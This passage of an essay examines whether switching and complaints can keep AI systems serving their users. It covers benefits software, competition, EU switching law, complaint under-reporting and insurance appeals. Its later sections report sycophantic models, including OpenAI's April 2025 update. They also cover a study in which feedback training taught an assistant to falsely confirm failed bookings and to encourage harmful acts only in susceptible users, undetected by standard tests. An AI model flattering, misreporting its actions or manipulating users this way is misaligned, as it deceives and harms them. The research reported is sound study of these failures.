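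*Le règne de ChatGPT commence à s'éroder* (2026), a French news report from 24matins, describes users as switching assistants more while the market grows. ChatGPT's falling share is weaker evidence of switching than it looks, because a service can lose share without losing users. If it keeps all 1 billion of its users while its rivals grow from 800 million to 1.2 billion, its share falls from 56% to 45%. A lower share does show that new users see alternatives.

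Consumers can generally leave a chatbot fairly easily, and this will probably remain true for people who only ask it questions. It's much less clear that people who use agents will be able to leave as easily.

### One benefits office

Competition among AI suppliers does not give a benefits claimant another agency to turn to. Suppose twenty companies sell software for assessing claims, each with 5% of the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is then 500, and an agency that dislikes its software has plenty of alternatives. But a claimant must deal with the one agency that handles her benefit, which has 100% of the market from her side, so the index she faces is 10,000. It would stay at 10,000 even if another supplier entered and lowered the index for agencies.

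She depends on the agency to leave on her behalf, and the agency weighs its own costs. Suppose faulty software wrongly withholds $4 million a year from claimants, and replacing it would cost the agency $6 million. Replacement would pay for itself within two years if the agency counted the claimants' losses as its own. But the agency keeps the money that claimants lose, so if it considered only its own budget, it would be paying $6 million to become $4 million a year worse off. Lower switching costs would therefore help only if the agency already wanted to pay people correctly.

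### Can competition align AI?

A more ambitious argument for competition is that it could make AI serve people well even if every provider's aims differ from theirs. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this mathematically in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. Their main example is a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies.

Two companies each make one drug and one AI medical assistant. A patient gets a benefit of 0.7 from the right drug and 0.5 from the wrong one, and the right drug varies from patient to patient. The doctor cares only about this benefit. Each company cares about it too, but gets an extra 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its drug. If the first company had the market to itself, its assistant would recommend its own drug to everyone, because 0.5 + 0.3 is more than 0.7.

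Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, one company gets the extra 0.3 and the other doesn't, so the average of the two companies' aims is always the patient's benefit plus 0.15. Because the 0.15 is the same for every drug, this average ranks the choices exactly as the doctor does, even though neither company's aim matches hers.

Collina and colleagues call the general form of this condition approximate market alignment. Let *u* be the user's utility, which scores how good each outcome is for her from 0 to 1, and let *U₁* to *Uₖ* be the utilities of the *k* providers. The condition holds if there are weights *w₁* to *wₖ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

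|*w₁U₁* + … + *wₖUₖ* + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. In geometric terms, the user's utility lies within *ε* of the convex hull of the providers' utilities, apart from a constant shift. The convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages. Nobody has to know the weights, which only need to exist.

Each provider first commits to a model, and the user then sees how the models behave and makes the best use of them. Under the theorem, in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own model, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. In the drug example *ε* is zero, so she does no worse.

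Suppose the two assistants had settled into a pattern of advice that left the doctor worse off than honest advice would. If either assistant became fully honest, she could follow its advice and prescribe the right drug every time. Patients would benefit more, so the average of the companies' aims would rise, and at least one company would gain from honesty. That company would switch, so the original pattern can't have been an equilibrium. When the biases cancel only approximately, the proof uses the approximation twice, once for each pattern of advice, which gives the 2*ε*.

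This version assumes that a single honest AI could tell the user enough to identify her best choice. Collina and colleagues drop that assumption in another version, where she tests all the models and then uses only the best one, and the same bound holds. In both versions, each provider cares about what she finally does, even if she does it on a rival's advice, and they don't compete for her fee. This differs from Hirschman's mechanism, in which lost revenue prompts a firm to improve.

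The experiments mainly tested whether real models are varied enough for the condition to hold. In one, the researchers used 100 variations of a prompt to get 100 sets of film ratings from a language model, then compared them with average human ratings. The best weighted average had 71% less squared error than the best single set. A simple average did worse than the best single set, so the weights matter. In an experiment on 1,000 ethical scenarios, the reduction was 52%, though the "human" judgements there also came from a language model. In simulated markets with up to six providers, adding a second provider usually helped the user considerably. These results make the condition plausible for films and survey-style questions, but real companies' commercial aims may differ more systematically than prompt variations do.

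A bias that all the providers share is the most serious problem for the theorem. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe a cheap generic drug that neither company makes. Neither company gets the extra 0.3 from the generic, so the average of their aims favours the two branded drugs by 0.15. The best available constant is halfway between 0 and 0.15, which makes *ε* 0.075. The theorem then allows the doctor's results to fall 0.15 short of the best possible, and both assistants may do better by not mentioning the generic. Adding more companies that sell branded drugs wouldn't fully solve this, since none of them would profit from the generic either. Likewise, if every chatbot company wants people to spend more time chatting, every weighted average of their aims includes that wish.

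The theorem also assumes a user who understands how every model behaves, draws the right conclusions from the models' outputs and acts on them, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It further assumes that she can switch providers without any loss. Suppose instead that switching reduces her utility by *s*. She then switches only if a rival is better by more than *s*, so the guarantee in the version where she picks one model weakens from 2*ε* to the larger of 2*ε* and *s*. If the providers' biases cancelled perfectly but switching reduced her utility by 0.2, she could remain 0.2 below the best outcome indefinitely.

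The theorem protects whoever selects and uses the models, which in a welfare system is the agency rather than the claimants. If the agency wants to pay everyone what the law provides, competition should bring it more accurate software, which also benefits claimants. But if it mainly wants to spend less, competition should bring it software that cuts spending more effectively, and a supplier that offered to find underpaid claimants would lose the contract. Even if the theorem held perfectly, with *ε* at zero and no switching costs, the software could be closely aligned with an agency that was breaking the law.

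Collina and colleagues assume one user, or many users who all want the same thing. They suggest extending the model to people with different aims, which could show how competition might serve a varied group of subscribers. The extended model would still leave out a claimant whose agency chooses the AI system, unless she had a say in that choice.

### Making it easier to leave

The EU has gone further than most governments in trying to lower switching costs. Its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, includes rules on switching between "data processing services", mainly cloud computing and software that runs on it. Penningtons Law's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that foreign companies must also comply if they serve EU customers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, whoever holds the contract, including a consumer, can leave on no more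 than two months' notice. If an agency rents its claims software, its claimants wouldn't have this right because the agency holds the contract.

In the EU, a cloud provider can currently charge a customer for the direct costs of switching. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching at all, and this includes egress fees (charges for moving data out). *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists many costs that will remain. The customer may have to pay its own engineers to reconnect applications, pay two providers during the move, and rebuild any feature that the new service lacks. For example, if an agency would spend €50,000 on egress fees, €900,000 on rebuilding connections and €600,000 on training staff, the ban cuts its bill by about 3%.

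The ban also doesn't fully protect customers who want to compare two systems. Nordqvist notes that a provider can still charge the actual cost of moving data when a customer keeps the old service while using a second one. An agency might want to run both for several months to see where their decisions differ, which would be one of the better ways to find a fault.

A customer's right to leave has limits. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unsettled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand the transfer of its data. DLA Piper notes that even if the customer can leave early, a proportionate termination charge may be lawful. The old provider also does not always have to ensure that exported data will work elsewhere. Providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, must help customers achieve equivalent results on the new service, but Taylor Wessing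 reads the law as not requiring this of other providers.

Some of the rules may soon get looser. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would exempt custom-made services from most of the switching duties if the contract dates from before 12 September 2025. The exemption wouldn't cover basic infrastructure, and Taylor Wessing notes that the rules on switching charges would still apply. Government agencies often buy custom-made software, so the exemption could matter a good deal for older welfare systems. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow.

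It is too early to know what the Act has achieved. The Commission has until 12 September 2028 to report on how the switching rules have affected prices and the diversity of services, according to the Act's text on EUR-Lex. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, after their share had grown slowly for two years. A year later it was 61%. This drop during the Act's first year is poor evidence of the European law's effect, because the figures are worldwide and demand for AI lifted total cloud spending by 55% that year.

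Consumers have simpler tools for moving an assistant's memory. A user can ask her old assistant to write out what it remembers about her, then paste the result into a new one. EU data protection law also gives her the right to move personal data she has provided from one service to another, though regulators don't read this as covering what a company has inferred about her. It is unclear how many people have switched because of these tools. They do little for someone whose agent has access to a dozen accounts, because she still has to give the new agent permission for each one. Copying a memory can also carry over a problem. If the old assistant recorded that she "prefers encouraging feedback", the new one may flatter her from the first day.

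For public bodies, the most useful tool is probably an exit clause, which sets out what the supplier must hand over when the contract ends. Recital 96 of the Data Act encourages standard clauses and points to guidance on public procurement. The Commission published draft clauses on switching, exit and termination in November 2025, according to the law firm Maples Group, and recommended a set in October 2026. The recommended clauses aren't binding, so an agency benefits only if it puts them into its contracts, and the recommendation is too recent to have had much effect.

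A good exit clause for a benefits system would have to cover the written rules and a record of which decisions the agency later reversed on appeal, as well as the past decisions themselves. Suppose the old software treated back pay as regular monthly income, and the agency gives its new supplier only ten years of past decisions to train or test a replacement on. The new software may well reproduce the fault, because the wrong decisions would be treated as correct answers. Even the appeal record would contain only the errors that somebody had challenged.

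## What complaints reveal and whose harm they miss

A benefits claimant who writes "you counted my back pay as monthly income" reports a specific error, which a company can't learn from a cancelled subscription alone. A clerk can check her file, and if she is right, her letter is enough to find the fault. A programmer can also search for everyone else who received back pay that year.

Few complaints identify the cause of a problem, because people see what a system did to them but seldom why. A person is more likely to write that her payment is too low, which could have a dozen causes. What a complaint reveals also depends on its form.

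| Form of voice | What it carries | Who usually receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-down | One answer disappointed someone, with no reason attached | The provider, as data |
| Support ticket | A person's own account of the problem | Support staff, or a chatbot |
| Bug report | Steps that reproduce the fault | Engineers who can fix it |
| Formal appeal | One disputed decision, with evidence | A reviewer who can change that decision |
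| Public post | An example that others can compare with their own | Anyone, including journalists and rivals |
| Protest | A demand, and a show of how many people support it | Managers and politicians |

A thumbs-down takes a second, so providers collect many of them and can use them to train later models, but a rating alone, like a cancellation, doesn't explain what went wrong. A bug report is far more useful to an engineer, but writing one takes some skill and usually requires running the system again, which a benefits claimant can't do. An appeal suits her better because it puts her evidence before someone with power over her payment, even if that person can't change the software. Posts and protests often contain less detail about any one case, but they can embarrass an agency that has ignored appeals.

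### Why a company might want more complaints

In *Defensive Marketing Strategy by Customer Complaint Management* (1987), the marketing scholars Claes Fornell and Birger Wernerfelt used Hirschman's theory to argue that companies should encourage complaints. A company often can't observe which customers it has let down, and many of them leave without complaining. A complaint identifies one of these customers while the company can still keep her. Keeping her may cost less than advertising for a replacement, so a company can profit from making it easy to complain and compensating customers generously, sometimes with more than its profit on the sale.

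Suppose an AI company spends $100 on advertising to win each new subscriber, and a $40 refund persuades anyone who complains to stay. If 100 people complain, the refunds cost $4,000. The company breaks even if 40 of them would otherwise have left, because replacing those 40 would cost the same. If fewer would have left, it loses money on the refunds. But it also learns about the fault from the complaints, and fixing it may keep other customers who never complained.

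The argument is reversed for an agency that saves money when claimants give up, because it has a financial reason to make complaining hard.

People outside the company at fault can also learn from complaints if they can read them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collects complaints about banks and lenders, and for years it published many of them in the customers' own words. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reported in August that the bureau would stop because it was concerned that the accounts were one-sided. Tal (2026), in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, objects that the industry is losing a vital source of business intelligence. The accounts are one-sided, as complaints generally are, but a bank that sees only its own complaints can't tell whether a fault is unique to it or came with software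 that ten other banks also use.

### Faults that users found first

Zoom's software failed to recognise a Black man's face and erased him from a video call. His colleague, a researcher named Madland, posted a picture of the two of them on Twitter, whose software cropped it to show only Madland. He posted about that too, and other users began testing the cropping with their own pictures. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it and had missed the problem. The company later took steps to change it.

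Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, examined this case and three others in which users investigated an algorithm themselves. They argue that users can find faults that professional testers miss, because users have backgrounds and encounter situations that the testers didn't think of. One product team spent months looking for racial and gender bias in its image-captioning system, but learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

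The people in these cases needed one another, since a single odd crop could be chance. On the review site Yelp, many small-business owners jointly investigated whether the site's review filter was biased against businesses that didn't buy its advertising. The filter was making decisions about them, so decision subjects, not just users, can investigate a system. But the owners had money at stake and could look up other businesses' reviews. A claimant can't see her neighbour's calculation or rerun her own with a different income, so she can't easily test a suspicion.

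Shen and colleagues chose cases that had already attracted attention, so their study can't show how often a fault goes unnoticed, or how often people suspect one and pursue it without success.

### From 10,000 errors to 400 complaints

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benefits system makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a year. If 40% of the people affected notice, that leaves 4,000. If half of those know how to object, 2,000 remain, and if a fifth of them do object, the agency receives 400 complaints, or one for every 25 errors.

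An agency that knew all three percentages could multiply 400 by 25 to get the true number of errors, but agencies rarely know them. If only 10% of people had noticed, the same 10,000 errors would have produced 100 complaints. A manager who saw complaints fall from 400 to 100 might think the system had become four times more accurate.

Differences in how often groups complain cause a worse problem. Suppose one fault causes 1,000 errors among people who complain about 20% of them, and another causes 4,000 errors among people who complain about 2%. The agency gets 200 complaints about the first fault and 80 about the second. If it starts with the fault that draws the most complaints, it helps the less harmed group first. This happens whenever the more harmed group complains less often and complaint rates differ by a larger factor than errors do. In this example, complaint rates differ tenfold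 and errors fourfold.

The agency could avoid the problem by rechecking a random sample of decisions. If it had made 20,000 decisions about each group and staff rechecked 500 from each, they would find about 25 errors in the first group and 100 in the second, even if nobody had complained.

City complaint lines offer evidence that reporting rates differ in practice. Cities rely on residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees to decide where to send crews. Measuring who under-reports is hard because nobody has a full list of the problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved this by looking at repeat reports. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the tree almost certainly exists, so the pace of further reports indicates how readily people there report things. If further reports arrive every two days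 in one neighbourhood and every six days in another, the first report probably took about three times as long in the second.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and more than 900,000 in Chicago. They found that reporting speed differed substantially between neighbourhoods, along socioeconomic lines. The method would be hard to use on benefits decisions, because only one household receives each decision letter, whereas a whole street can see a fallen tree.

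People also report more problems when reporting is easier. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, cite research showing that an app for requesting city services in Boston led to a 33% increase in reports, presumably without a matching increase in problems.

Some people notice a harm and blame themselves for it. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 people in India who had used instant-loan apps. These apps often lend between $7 and $1,500, and use machine learning on data such as phone and social media activity to decide who gets a loan. Everyone interviewed had lost significant income during the pandemic and had few other places to turn for money. They accepted harsh terms and high fees, and kept using the apps despite the risk of abuse and recurring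 debt. They tended to take responsibility for their bad experiences rather than get angry with the lenders. Several were delighted to take part because they wanted to thank the loan companies.

Interviews with 29 people can't show how common this attitude is, but a lender that judged its software by complaints would probably have counted these borrowers as satisfied.

### Refusals that nobody appeals

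Health insurance is one of the few fields with good figures on how many people challenge a decision and how many succeed. In the US, the government pays private insurers to run Medicare Advantage plans, which cover people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nearly all members need prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the care before it agrees to pay. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the published figures don't separate those decisions from the rest, so they are evidence about appeals in general and not about AI.

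*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed (about 380,000). About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

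A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer was wrong the first time, because the original request may have lacked documents. The 80.7% reversal rate also doesn't apply to the unchallenged refusals, since people probably appeal their strongest cases. Still, if just one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, that would be about 360,000, nearly as many as all the reversals.

The first figures for 2025 cover only the largest insurers. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), these insurers reversed 67% of the non-urgent Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed. The drop from 80.7% may mean little, because the two figures cover different insurers and different kinds of request. The new reporting rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so a reported reversal rate of 0% could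 mean either that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

Reversals were less common in two other markets, at 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, whereas the other two markets have no automatic outside review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more closely.

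The inspector general has also studied refusals of care after a hospital stay. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) reports that the nursing-facility data came from 19 companies with 29.3 million members and covered June 2024. The table shows results for three kinds of facility, taken from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

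| Type of facility | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers refused 120 of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility. Patients or providers appealed about 22 of these refusals and won about 21, while the other 98 went unchallenged. According to the AHA, a hospital trade association, NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all nursing-facility requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed.

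KFF suggests why an insurer might accept a 95% reversal rate, even though it should make the insurer doubt its first decisions. If the insurer expects few appeals, it can grant nearly all of them to keep them from reaching the independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's public star rating. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per nursing-facility stay in 2023. At that price, the 98 refusals that were not appealed would still save the insurer almost $1.6 million, minus whatever it spent on other care for those patients.

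KFF offers this only as a possibility, and the figures can't show what insurers intend. Patients who appeal usually get redress, but whatever insurers intend, they have little financial reason to correct how they make their first decisions.

### Chatbots between people and staff

In October 2026, 28 Belgian ombudsman services, which help people in disputes with companies and public bodies, jointly warned about automated systems. The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026) reported that growing numbers of people were getting stuck in chatbots and rigid web forms and often giving up on asserting their rights. The telecoms ombudsman, Luc Tuerlinckx, described callers as "regularly trapped in an endless AI loop" without reaching a person. Highly educated people who were comfortable with technology got stuck too.

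The services received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in 2025, nearly 10,000 more than in 2024. The total covers everything from energy bills to notaries, and ordinary web forms caused some of the problems, so it isn't a count of AI problems. It also leaves out anyone who gave up before finding an ombudsman.

The Consumentenbond, a Dutch consumer association, found similar frustration when it polled more than 10,000 members of its panel. Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026) reported that seven in ten of those who had used a customer-service chatbot got no answer to their question, and that they then often found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee. Panel members may be more critical than most consumers, but they are probably also better at reaching an employee.

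In the invented example, a chatbot that turned away half of the 400 people trying to complain would cut complaints to 200, but the system would still make 10,000 errors. Managers might well credit the chatbot with solving people's problems. The 200 who got through would also tend to have more time and confidence than those who gave up.

Some governments now require alternatives to chatbots. Since the start of 2026, Belgian federal departments have had to offer contact by telephone, by post and at a counter. Wilson reports in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that new EU rules will soon let shoppers ask for human help. Such rules need enforcement. Companies in the Netherlands have had to display an email address and telephone number prominently since May 2022, but the Consumentenbond found that many still don't.

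### Complaints that AI helps to write

AI has also made complaining much easier. A claimant can photograph a decision letter, ask a chatbot whether the amount looks right, and have a draft appeal a minute later. This could raise every percentage in the invented example. If 60% of people noticed the error, 75% of those knew how to object, and 40% of those who knew how did object, the 10,000 errors would produce 1,800 complaints instead of 400.

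Many people already get this kind of help. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints to the CFPB and estimated that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text by August 2024. The share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% in areas with more, so AI may be helping people who find formal letters hard to write. But it was only 10.9% in less urban areas, compared with 18.2% in highly urban ones. These figures describe areas, not individuals, and Liang and colleagues did not determine whether the help led to better outcomes.

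The offices that receive complaints are under strain. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources linked AI to a surge in requests to government, including complaints, lawsuits and requests for information. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The study included only cases where somebody had already blamed AI, so it can't establish that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

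Two other increases in complaints have several possible causes, so neither is good evidence that banks or landlords were making more mistakes. Complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reported that the bureau blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers for abusing its complaint portal. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman were over 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists AI as one cause alongside housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

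AI-written complaints can also make the fault they are about harder to find. 凤凰网科技's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Guardian, cites a British group of local-government lawyers as saying that most complaints had grown to ten times their former length. The longest they knew of was about 200 pages. Some letters cite foreign cases that don't apply in the UK, and staff still have to work out whether the letters contain a real grievance.

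Standard forms may help with this. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined 12,451 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in US federal courts. Among those not on a standard form, the median density of legal citations was 51% higher in complaints flagged as AI-assisted than in complaints from before such tools existed. Complaints on standard forms showed no such increase. But a form can leave no room for an unexpected fault, as the Belgian ombudsmen's warning about rigid web forms suggests.

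Chatbots can also give people false confidence. In Business AM's *AI-klachten overbelasten Belgische klanten- en ombudsdiensten* (2026), Pieter-Jan De Koning of Belgium's federal ombudsman service warns that invented facts or law can convince people they are in the right, which makes them less willing to compromise. Myriam Parys, who leads the Flemish ombudsman service, accepts that AI can help people who struggle to put a problem into words, but she has noticed that the forceful tone of AI-written emails often disappears once staff telephone the sender. Her service is introducing a prompt that people can paste into a chatbot to get a shorter, more factual complaint. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to "submit something short and to the point".

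The length of complaints matters because reading time is limited. Suppose an office has 40 hours a week for reading complaints and receives 400 that take six minutes each, which is just enough time to read them all. If AI doubles the number to 800 and each takes 15 minutes, the office can read only 160, less than half as many as before.

AI could also help the people who receive complaints. Software that grouped the 800 letters might find 60 that mention back pay, a pattern that clerks reading separate letters could easily miss. Governments had introduced AI tools in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, though most of these tools handled a single step in the process.

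In 17% of the cases, governments instead made it harder to submit requests, for example by blocking some submissions. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Such obstacles are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills the most. Suppose a fee in the earlier example left the first group's complaint rate at 20% and halved the second group's to 1%. The agency would then get 200 complaints about the fault that caused 1,000 errors and 40 about the fault that caused 4,000.

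## Users who are satisfied with a misaligned system

People leave or object only if they notice a fault and dislike it, so even an office with unlimited time to read complaints learns nothing from those who see nothing to complain about. Some people enjoy the trait that harms them, such as a chatbot's flattery. Others never see the fault, for example because an assistant tells them it has cancelled a subscription when it hasn't. A system can also influence the judgement people use to assess it. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him may well rate it highly for taking him seriously.

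A system can be misaligned with its users' interests and still get excellent ratings from them. A provider that trains its models on those ratings may make the misalignment worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the extremely sycophantic ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025, so outsiders can follow what the company knew at each stage.

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which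 had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A modest change in how the two signals are weighted can teach the model to flatter people, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

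In OpenAI's tests before release, the model did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each new model by talking to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

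The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and complaints soon followed. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary that cites Bloomberg, when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted on 30 April that several journalists had contacted him about the problem. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

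OpenAI was also watching its own data that weekend, so its accounts don't show exactly how much the public posts contributed. But public complaints probably contributed the most. The company's routine data on the same model had been favourable a few days earlier, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

A model can do well in a live trial even if many people would hate it. Suppose 50% of users prefer the new version, 40% can't tell the difference and 10% find it repulsive. The trial would look like a success, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 10% would be 50 million people. They can post the answers that repelled them, and some people who had enjoyed the flattery may change their minds when they see it in someone else's conversation.

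Users could also compare the new version with the previous week's. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering in each of several updates, nobody would have had such a clear contrast to post about.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when live trials look good. If the company keeps this promise, it will be less likely to release a harmful model just because users like it.

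### Flattery that people prefer

Plenty of milder flattery remained in other models after one extreme version was withdrawn. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, and found that on average they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

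The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people in the US each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Some got a sycophantic model, which endorsed their actions about as often as leading products do, and others got one that disapproved. Those who talked to the sycophantic model ended up more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher.

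In another of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Many also described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so they are unlikely to complain about bias.

The study may overstate people's taste for flattery. It had no neutral model, so some participants may simply have disliked being told off. It also measured what people intended to do after brief exposure, and they might tire of flattery over several months. In April 2025, many people found strong flattery off-putting within days. Customer reactions therefore probably push providers towards mild flattery, which pleases people without being obvious enough to annoy them.

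*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

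In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. People who submit ratings may not be typical, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Still, a provider that trained on these ratings without correcting for the problem would reward some of the conversations it should most want to prevent.

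Paying evaluators or using another model to score answers doesn't automatically fix this. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer and then scores answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for harm.

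### Faults that never reach the screen

Users can only rate what they can see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from this limitation. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

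In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A real traveller might not discover a false confirmation until she reached the airport, long after she had rated the conversation.

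The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking. That fault is harder to spot, because a traveller who stays at home may believe she changed her own mind.

In another scenario, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded good advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from details about their personalities and encouraged only them. If a service with a million users had this fault, 20,000 people would get dangerous advice they liked, and the other 980,000 would see nothing wrong.

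Users who tried to investigate this fault together would have trouble reproducing it, because the chatbot would give most of them sensible advice. When Twitter users tested the site's photo cropping, anyone could upload a picture and see the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the chatbot's fault either, since the model scored about the same as before training.

These are old results from small models, though the researchers saw similar harmful behaviour in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. They designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how often this happens in real products. The experiments do show that a model can learn to target a small minority without anyone intending it to.

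### When the system influences the judge

Sharma and colleagues also found conversations where harm seemed to have already happened. In about 50 instances, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false ideas that Claude had validated. Some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most still expressed belief rather than regret, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

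Users reacted differently in another group of about 50 instances. They had used Claude to write, or help write, messages to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to, and had sent them. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

One likely reason for the difference is that the messages got a reaction from someone outside the chat. If a message hurts a partner, the sender has evidence that the advice was bad. Someone who believes in a conspiracy can treat a friend's doubts as part of it, then go back to the chatbot for reassurance. In conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, users often sought validation and built on what the model told them, but rarely tested it against reality.

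The researchers could only detect regret that users expressed in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who changed their mind a month later. Even so, users see no reason to complain while they still hold the belief, which may be when the harm is greatest.

### Manipulation at the point of leaving

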